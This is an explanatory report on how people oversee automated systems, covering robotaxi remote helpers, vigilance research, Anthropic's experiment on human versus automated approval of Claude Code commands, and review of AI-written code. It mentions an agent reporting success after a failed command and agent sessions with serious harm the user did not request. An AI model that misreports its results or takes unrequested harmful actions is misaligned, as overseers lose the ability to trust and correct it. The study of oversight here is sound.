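In February 2026 the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote helpers work. Most let the helpers give only advice. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that helpers at Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, can tell a truck about things like an unusual road closure. The truck acts on this information only if it can find a safe way to do so. If no helper answers, the truck should manage on its own, for instance by pulling off the freeway.

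Waymo's helpers also give advice, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle. The company has a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained helper can use it to prompt the car to move a short distance onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at a fixed angle. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, nobody has used the tool outside training.

Tesla gives its helpers the most control. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards over a short distance. They can also drive it remotely, taking over at no more than 2 miles per hour and going no faster than 10. Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a rare last resort.

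The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave to Markey's staff. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between car and helper, not including the time the helper needs to think and answer.

| Company | Where helpers work | Most direct action available | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Giving advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | Approving or suggesting a manoeuvre | Usually 100–140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
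| Motional | Nevada | Approving or suggesting a path | 300 milliseconds from car to helper; 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | Giving advice | 200 milliseconds |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Driving at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Prompting a stopped car forward at 2 mph | Median of 150 milliseconds from the US; 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | United States | Suggesting a path | 333 milliseconds at worst |

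Remote helpers can be shared among many cars much more easily when they give advice than when they drive. A car that steers and brakes itself can wait a few seconds for an answer, and the helper can then take a request from any other car. A remote driver has to stay with one car and react to live video, where even a short delay can be dangerous.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe, but says no research has established how much delay is safe when helpers only give advice. Its concern about the extra tenth of a second when Waymo's helpers are in the Philippines therefore seems overstated. Waymo says answers take seconds on average, so the helper's thinking time and any queue will usually matter more than the distance.

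### What the car companies disclose

Waymo is the most open of the seven about how many remote helpers it has. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

The number of cars per helper for routine requests is uncertain. Not all 3,000 cars are on the road at once, which would make the number lower. But the 70 helpers include a team that deals with collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 are available for ordinary questions. Waymo told Markey that its ratios of helpers to vehicles were confidential.

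About half of Waymo's helpers work in the Philippines. The whole collision team is in the United States, so the Philippine helpers must make up more than half of those who handle routine requests. Waymo supervises them partly through contractors and requires them to hold a Philippine driving licence. Markey's staff found that no other company used helpers abroad, and objected that a foreign licence doesn't show knowledge of American road rules. Waymo says it trains the helpers on those rules.

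All seven companies refused to disclose how often helpers step in, but Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy helpers on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and the cars provide about 400,000 rides in that time. That is less than two minutes of a helper's time per ride, including time spent waiting for requests. If each request took ten seconds, helpers could handle about ten per ride, so the figures don't show whether help is rare or frequent.

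The companies argue that a raw count of requests would mislead people. Waymo says its cars may ask for advice even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the "vast majority" of requests before a helper answers. It also says requests per mile have fallen. May Mobility objected that companies define such figures differently, and several companies said competitors could exploit the figures.

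The argument about raw counts is reasonable, but it doesn't justify disclosing nothing. The companies could instead report how often a car stood still waiting for a helper, how long it waited, and how bad the worst hour of the year was. These figures would show the burden on other people much better than raw counts would. The worst hour matters because an average would hide the hours in which a pool of helpers breaks down.

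Motional, another robotaxi company, said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its helpers' interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%. These shares show that the mix of problems changed, but the total number of requests could have fallen or risen.

The companies' main safety argument is that the car stays in control and will reject dangerous advice. Waymo also reports that, over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. That is the company's own comparison, and it measures the cars and their helpers together.

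Cars can still act on bad advice. Markey's staff describe an incident, investigated by the National Transportation Safety Board, in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a helper gave it incorrect information. They wonder whether the helper lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture, but present no evidence for either. The car's own checks may be weakest in cases like this. It can detect whether its path is clear, but if it needed a person to interpret the situation, it may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

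Markey's staff found no federal standards for remote assistance when they wrote their report, but California had some rules. In their letters, Zoox cites state requirements for training helpers, and Nuro says that California's motor vehicle department reviews Nuro's helpers in California and adds them to the company's permits. Waymo reports that the certification company TÜV SÜD audited its programme in 2025 and found that it followed a voluntary industry guide.

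### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco showed how pooling can fail. At one point it affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street, some during a ride.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why its cars were delayed during the large power cut. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it first deployed the cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and requests surged. Helpers fell behind, and the delays added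 to the congestion.

The requests were correlated because a single event led cars all over the city to send the same request at about the same time. A staffing plan that assumes independent requests gives no protection against this. Waymo's statement that cars resolve most requests themselves offers little reassurance either. It may well be true on an ordinary day, but cars that wait for confirmation are exceptions, and on that Saturday many of them were waiting at once.

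Sharing helpers between cities softens such a shock but may not absorb it. Suppose the 3,000 cars in the illustrative fleet are spread evenly over six cities, and the power fails in one of them, affecting 500 cars. If each of those cars goes from one request an hour to one every 17 minutes, the whole pool of 70 helpers reaches its limit. At one request every eight or nine minutes, the fleet's total requests double to 100 a minute. A car that meets one dark traffic signal after another could reach that rate even if it asked for help at only some of them.

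A backlog can also make itself worse. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre at Stanford University, observed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Helpers may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Each request may then take longer, and cars stuck behind a stalled one may send requests of their own.

The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Adding helpers doesn't help a car that has lost its connection. In its account, Waymo blames the backlog and doesn't mention lost connections, so it's unclear how much they mattered. The company also doesn't say how many cars got stuck or for how long, which makes the 7,000 successful crossings hard to interpret.

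Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, directed cars to pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, which reduced the need for the human confirmation that had become a bottleneck. This is probably more practical than employing hundreds of extra helpers for a rare event, and it may be safe if the cars handle dark signals well. But it only prepares them for a kind of emergency that Waymo has already seen.

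As a more general safeguard, Zoox monitors how busy its helpers are and can bring in more of them, move requests to another centre or reduce the number of robotaxis available. With fewer cars in service, the company loses revenue and some customers wait longer, but fewer cars are likely to get stuck in traffic. Zoox has to reduce the number early, because cars already on the road may still need help.

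### Costs to other road users and emergency services

Several companies design their cars to stop safely when they can't get help. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, but "risk" here mainly means the risk of a crash, and a stopped car may still block a lane.

Suppose a stalled robotaxi delays ten other drivers by five minutes each. They lose 50 minutes in total because the company didn't have a remote helper free for one minute. The company pays its helpers but doesn't pay the drivers for their time, so it has a financial reason to employ fewer helpers than would be best overall. Bad publicity and the threat of losing a permit give it a reason to employ more.

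Public employees do some of the work too. During the power cut, police officers had to direct traffic by hand. Waymo attributes this to the dark signals, and many junctions would have needed officers even without robotaxis, but the stalled cars probably made their job harder. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other emergency workers to deal with its cars. The training should help them at a fire or crash, but it takes up their time.

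Axios warned that the obstruction could be far worse in an earthquake, flood or fire, when hundreds of robotaxis might freeze at once. Requests for remote help could surge while networks are damaged and emergency vehicles urgently need the streets.

Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for an emergency worker or a Tesla employee to reach it. Aurora rules out remote driving, and says this prevents outsiders from taking control of its trucks. For a single stranded car, Tesla's approach could spare other people a lot of trouble. It would help less in a citywide backlog, because driving a car out of the way takes a helper longer than answering a question, so the same number of helpers would handle fewer requests.

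## Watching for rare failures and staying able to fix them

The shop robots in Tokyo and most driverless cars alert a human overseer when they get stuck. Many overseers of other agents get no alert, so they have to notice failures themselves while the agent carries on, and they need the skill to fix them. Noticing and fixing failures can both become harder as the agent improves, and laziness is only one of the reasons.

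### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers may regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them, but can automate only what they know how to automate. They leave the operator with the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that they may have given little thought to supporting.

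Once a system is automated, its operators mainly watch it and take over when it fails. Citing research on attention, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails.

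Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the machine. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, yet the company may have bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises a trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to the AI model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have gained so little because they couldn't tell when to prefer the model's answer to their own.

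Taking over from an automated system requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the expert may perform like the beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and people acquire it only by applying it and seeing the results. Some people worried that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never learn those skills.

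An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Before automation, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the plant. Someone who suddenly has to take over has no such preparation, and something is probably already wrong, so the job takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

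This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it applies best to machines that someone has to stabilise quickly. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever that is simple and cheap, and thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. The argument applies less well to a coding agent, which can often stop and wait an hour for a person, or to the helpers in Manila, who may handle 50 interventions in a shift and so get plenty of practice. It applies much better to Waymo's tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road, which helpers had used only in training.

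Bainbridge also anticipated silent failures. An automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", whereas an agent that reports success after a failed command hides the failure.

### Three reasons people miss failures

Psychologists distinguish three effects that can make an overseer miss a failure. They have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

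Vigilance decline is the drop in detection as people keep watching. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s to find out how long radar operators' shifts should be. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes the task. People watched a pointer that moved one step around a circle every second, and they had to report each time it skipped a step. It did so 12 times in 20 minutes, or on 1% of its movements.

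*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over two hours. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reproduces curves from three laboratories, in which detection fell from roughly 67% to 85% at the start to roughly 50% to 75% after 80 to 120 minutes. People missed many signals from the start but kept catching at least half, so Bainbridge's claim that such watching is impossible seems too strong.

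Automation complacency arises when people trust a machine and have other things to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed low, stayed high, or switched between the two every ten minutes.

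After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at catching the system's failures if its reliability had stayed constant. When they had no other task, they caught the failures very well, whatever the reliability, which suggests that they missed failures because their attention was on other work. The Taobao workers who supervised an agent while handling several chats of their own were in a similar position. The results also suggest that a steady failure rate can make people complacent even if it isn't especially low.

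The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things because they are rare. It can occur in a short search with no machine involved. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts the original experiment, in which Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Expertise doesn't remove the effect. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which specialists missed 30% of cancers during ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancers were common.

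People may miss extremely rare targets even more often. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* draws on millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items. Players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The two groups contained different items, so some of the gap may be due to how easy they were to recognise.

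### How much evidence a reviewer should demand

Some of these misses follow from sound reasoning. Suppose a share p of an agent's outputs are failures, and a reviewer notices something odd in one of them. Let L be how many times more likely that oddity is in a failure than in a good output. By Bayes' rule, the odds that this output is a failure are L × p/(1−p). If a missed failure costs M and a false alarm costs F, the reviewer should raise the alarm only when

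L > (1−p)/p × F/M.

If a false alarm and a missed failure are equally bad, L has to exceed 9 when 10% of outputs fail and 99 when 1% fail. A detail that justified an alarm about the old agent may not justify one about its more reliable successor.

This rule comes from signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity (how well they can tell failures from good outputs) from their criterion (how much evidence they need before flagging an output). The table shows a hypothetical reviewer whose sensitivity never changes. How suspicious an output looks follows a bell curve for both good outputs and failures, with failures averaging two standard deviations higher. The reviewer follows the rule exactly and treats missing a failure and flagging a good output as equally bad.

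| Share of outputs that fail | L must exceed | Share of failures caught | Failures missed per 10,000 outputs | False alarms per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 46% | 539 | 161 |
| 1% | 99 | 10% | 90 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.7% | 10 | Almost none |

As the agent improves, the reviewer catches a much smaller share of its failures, even while staying just as careful. Fewer failures get through in total because the agent makes fewer. But if the deployer responds to the drop in the failure rate from 10% to 1% by giving the agent six times as much work, the number of missed failures returns to about 540.

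Real people seem to adjust less than this. Under the same assumptions, someone who misses 7% of targets when half the images contain one should miss about 53% when only 1% of them do. Wolfe's participants missed 30%. They may have adjusted slowly or considered a miss worse than a false alarm.

Experiments support the idea that people change their criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded far more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because the smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The analysis also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

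The shift was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which teaches people how rare targets are. People who review an agent's work often never learn what they missed, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect for them.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, instead attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when they had the chance. These explanations are hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion. As *The vigilance decrement* points out, someone who has stopped paying attention reports neither real signals nor false ones, and someone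 who is very cautious about reporting also reports few of either. Rational adjustment probably explains some of the misses, but nobody knows what share.

The rule justifies fewer misses when failures do more harm. If a miss is 11 times as harmful as a false alarm, L only has to exceed 9, even when 1% of outputs fail. The reviewer in the table would then catch 46 of the 100 failures in 10,000 outputs instead of 10, and would raise about 177 false alarms.

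A false alarm uses up a reviewer's time and may annoy a colleague, while a miss may harm a customer the reviewer never meets. A reviewer who considers only the personal consequences will therefore demand too much evidence before raising an alarm. A deployer that wants more alarms has to allow reviewers time for the false ones.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

The best recent test of how well people watch an AI agent comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Its coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve individual commands, such as running a program or deleting a file. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this default with an automated check on several plans, and published an experiment supporting the change in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

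Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to calculate how often both or neither did.

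| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a person to the check would have raised the share of commands stopped only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6% (943 commands). The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. They therefore did worst on the commands the check missed, which are the ones a deployer would need a human backstop to catch.

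Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, while those who had already seen 50 or more requests refused it about 5% of the time. The check's performance stayed the same. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Testers who approve everything without reading may get through requests faster, which would make them more common among those who reached 50. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when each tester would see the command.

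If the decline is real, any of the three effects could have contributed to it. The testers had been working for a while, they had coding to think about, and each harmless request gave them more reason to expect another. By Laplace's rule of succession, someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees n harmless requests in a row could reasonably put the odds against the next one being dangerous at n + 1 to 1. Those odds are 6 to 1 after five requests and 51 to 1 after 50.

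Even at those odds, a person who reads and understands a clearly dangerous command should recognize the danger. Many testers probably didn't read it properly, which can also be a reasonable choice. If reading a request takes ten seconds and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a user spends nearly three hours reading for each dangerous command. That time is well spent if the command would wipe a company's customer database, but not if it would overwrite a scratch file. The testers were working in an artificial environment and had little to lose either way.

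People may therefore be more careful with their own code. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual, and real dangerous commands may be rarer and harder to recognise. So 13.6% could be either too low or too high an estimate for ordinary work.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the commands the agent asks to run but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Plans may need correcting more often. They also come up less often than commands and affect more of the work, so reading them is a better use of time. The 97% approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve at least 97% of commands if no more than 3% were bad.

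The biggest omission is the false-alarm rate. A check or a tester that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. Without knowing how many harmless commands each stopped, nobody can say how much of the check's advantage comes from better judgement and how much from a stricter policy. The software company Gusto found that the check blocked something in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure combines justified blocks with false alarms.

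Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It doesn't charge for the check on the plans where it became the default, but customers can get more work from a coding agent that runs for hours without interruption. Anthropic says that business users who adopted the check produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Anthropic also built the check and ran the comparison, and it doesn't explain in its account how it selected the dangerous commands. An outside group could repeat the experiment with its own commands and count the false alarms.

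Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker because people who chose the check may differ from those who didn't, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical. However, the data come from people working on their own projects.

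Even if the true human detection rate were three times as high, having people approve individual commands would be a poor safeguard against rare, dangerous ones. The experiment provides much less evidence about people who review finished work or see only a few requests a day.

### Do people lose the skill to take over?

Someone who notices a failure still needs the skill to repair it. The best evidence on whether AI erodes such skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Many of these doctors now use software that marks possible growths on the screen, and researchers can measure how many growths they find when the software is off.

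A Polish study that caused alarm in 2025 covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, some before they began using it routinely and some after. The share in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign rather than proof, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes over the same period, such as a different mix of patients.

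A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
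|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. Their apparent improvement afterwards almost disappears once the researchers adjust for differences between the patients. The doctors learned nothing lasting from the software, but they didn't get worse either.

The estimate for the experienced doctors is compatible with any rate from about 23%, which would be a fall, to about 31%, which would be a rise. A modest loss is still possible, but a fall as steep as the Polish one is just outside that range. This comparison is rough because the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The Norwegian study also had no control group, and several of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase.

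The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they largely ignored the software, they had little reason to lose any skill. The study would have been a better test of skill loss if they had come to depend on the software.

Bainbridge was also concerned about people who never acquire the skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the past records of six doctors and found that training with AI improved their later performance. Six people are too few to settle the matter, but the result counts against the idea that learning with AI always leaves people less able.

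In all three studies, the software only points out possible growths, and the doctor still steers the camera, examines the bowel and removes the growths. An AI agent that completes whole tasks leaves its overseer with much less practice, so these studies may underestimate how much skill the overseer loses. But a person repairing an agent's work can often take time to look things up, which a doctor can't easily do during an examination.

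### What restores detection and skill

Breaks work well against vigilance decline. Shalev reports that in Mackworth's experiment, 30 minutes of rest after the first half hour fully restored performance. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second pause every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Feedback on their performance also helped Mackworth's participants, but telling them to pay closer attention did not.

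A deployer could get a similar benefit by rotating people between watching and other work about every half hour. This is an inference from the research on breaks, and rotation would address only one of the three effects. A well-rested reviewer still has good reason to expect the next output to be fine.

The low-prevalence effect has proved hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only one increased detection of rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy, short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, also increased false alarms.

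Planted test cases are a more practical version of this, and airports already use them. Software inserts a fake weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, then identifies it as a test once the screener spots it. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted cases also improve detection of the real ones. Students searched for a letter T among many Ls. In one block of 250 searches, 10% contained a T. In another, the researchers mixed in 50 extra searches that each contained a T, and showed the students where it was after they answered. The students found more of the real Ts in the block with planted cases, and false alarms stayed rare.

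In a later experiment, 32 students looked for either a T or an O. They found 68.0% of the real targets without planted cases and 75.6% with them, which is a useful gain, but they still missed about a quarter. Eye tracking showed that, with planted cases, the students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter the researchers had planted most often, but examined no more of the display.

This explains the method's main weakness, which is that it may not help reviewers notice kinds of failure nobody thought to plant. Those are often the residual failures that matter most. When Becker and colleagues planted only one of the two letters, students got no better at finding the other. A deployer that plants only deleted files may therefore not help its reviewers notice a leaked password.

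Planting failures also takes reviewers' time. If an agent fails on 1% of 1,000 outputs, the deployer has to add 100 planted failures to raise the failure rate to 10%, which gives reviewers 10% more to read. In return, the deployer learns how many failures of the planted kinds its reviewers miss, which it can't learn from the failures they report. The deployer also has to make sure the planted failures never reach a customer. Anthropic's experiment avoided this risk by changing only the text that testers saw.

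Planted cases are better than deliberately making the agent less reliable. Parasuraman's participants caught more failures when the system's reliability varied, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer too.

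Letting people change their answers may also help, since hasty responses cause some of the misses. An approval could take effect after a short delay, during which the person can withdraw it. Making people wait before they answer, however, was one of the remedies that failed in Wolfe's experiments.

Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if that isn't feasible. She gave no figures for how well this works. An hour of manual work in an eight-hour shift would take an eighth of an overseer's time, although the overseer would also get some ordinary work done in that hour.

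Routine work doesn't prepare people for unusual failures, and a simulator can only reproduce faults that its designers know about. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of fixed responses. If a process can fail dangerously within seconds, even extensive practice may not be enough. She thought such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that it should not be built if that response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

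## Reviewing what coding agents produce

A coding agent's work can usually wait until someone has reviewed it, and developers on many teams already reviewed each other's code before AI arrived. This works as long as reviewers can keep up, but agents now write code much faster than people can read it.

### What a reviewer does

A programmer submits a finished change as a pull request, which shows the altered lines and explains their purpose. The reviewer works out what the change should do, looks for mistakes, considers whether the tests would catch likely problems, and may ask for corrections. Once someone approves the change, the team merges it into the main code, and it reaches users in a later release. If the change turns out to be faulty, the team can undo ("revert") it or fix it with another pull request.

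Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that this system depended on senior engineers reading code faster than junior engineers could write it, so nobody had to plan for review. Suppose ten programmers each write 100 lines a day and a reviewer reads 400 lines an hour. Review takes the team two and a half hours a day, or 15 minutes per person. If agents raise each programmer's output to 1,000 lines a day, review takes 25 hours a day, or two and a half hours per person.

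Each line may also take longer to review. A human author can usually explain a choice, but teams rarely keep an agent's reasoning with the code, so the reviewer has to reconstruct it. One developer whom Osmani quotes felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Osmani suggests having the agent record its goal and the options it rejected.

Someone has to check that code is correct and also take responsibility for it, which means being able to explain, repair and maintain it for years. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about this. They point out that a correct change can still be hard to review if it comes with no explanation, no evidence of testing and nobody who will maintain it. They call these gaps "reviewability debt" because the reviewer has to fill them.

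The respondents didn't reject AI-written code outright, but they wanted changes of limited scope, more evidence than a pass in the automatic tests, and an identifiable person who would own the code after the merge. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports a survey of 239 practitioners. Most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, though they described checking both in much the same ways. Both papers rely on what reviewers say they do.

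An AI reviewer can do much of the checking, but it can't take responsibility. If one AI system writes a change and another approves it, the code may be good, but no one will understand it when it breaks.

### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what followed, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The unnamed company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. It put no limit on its developers' use of AI tools, so conditions were unusually favourable.

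Because developers started using AI in different months, the researchers could compare the change in each new user's output with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. If output rose by 30% for a new user and by 10% for the colleagues, the researchers would attribute roughly 20 percentage points of the increase to AI. This is valid only if the new user's output would otherwise have followed the same trend as the colleagues'. It might not have, because developers chose when to start, and some may have changed their working habits at the same time.

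Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate is that AI raised output by 46% at the level of use reached by then. Two stricter methods put the average increase at about 14% and 18%, but neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. The size of AI's effect is therefore uncertain, but reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests whatever caused them.

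The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

The table converts the reported shares into numbers, starting from 100 pull requests before the surge. The conversion is approximate.

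| Pull requests | Share before | Share after | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% | 89 | 211 |
| – with a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| – approved without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by a person | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% | 19 | 260 |

He and colleagues call a review substantive if it includes a comment written by a person. The number of pull requests with a substantive review rose by about two thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. But the total number of pull requests tripled, so the share with a substantive review fell by almost half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

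A silent approval might follow a careful reading or no reading at all, and the records don't distinguish the two.

Automated review didn't clear the queue for human review either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a substantive review took more than about 63 hours from first draft to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank mainly because more changes skipped this queue. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

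### What the revert rate misses

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if weaker review had let in many more faulty changes. He and colleagues reasonably interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the measure leaves out a lot.

The number of faults can grow even when the fault rate is stable. The researchers estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer wrote 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts. Someone had to notice the fault behind each revert and undo the change.

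Another weakness of the estimates for individual developers is that they count the reverts a developer wrote, not how often colleagues had to revert that developer's work. They would miss the faulty work of a developer who merged bad code and left others to undo it. The company-wide rate avoids this problem, but it can't show who did the repairs.

Many teams fix a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one, so the researchers also looked for follow-up fixes. After 45.5% of pull requests, the author opened a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code) within a week. This happened about 5 percentage points more often after AI-written pull requests. But authors also opened new features more often after these, by nearly the same amount, so the extra fixes seem to reflect more activity overall rather than more mistakes to repair.

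This check counts only fixes the original author makes within 14 days. When a colleague repairs the code, an engineer gets called at night, or a fault surfaces in the third month, somebody else absorbs the failure and the check does not count it.

Bug fixes per developer grew faster than other work, to 2.6 times their earlier number. Without the company's issue tracker, nobody can tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Some of the increase may come from AI tools giving pull requests clearer titles, which made bug fixes easier to recognise.

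Above all, a team can revert only code it knows is wrong, so the revert rate doesn't reflect undiscovered security flaws or code that works today but that no one at the company understands. The data also contain no outages, customer complaints or measures of how hard the code is to maintain.

### Why much more code becomes few extra releases

Pull requests kept moving at this company partly because fewer of them had to wait for a person. Where people still do the later stages of the work, writing code faster may achieve much less.

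In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing and reviewing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many developers with no recorded adoption in the same year might have been using AI privately. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

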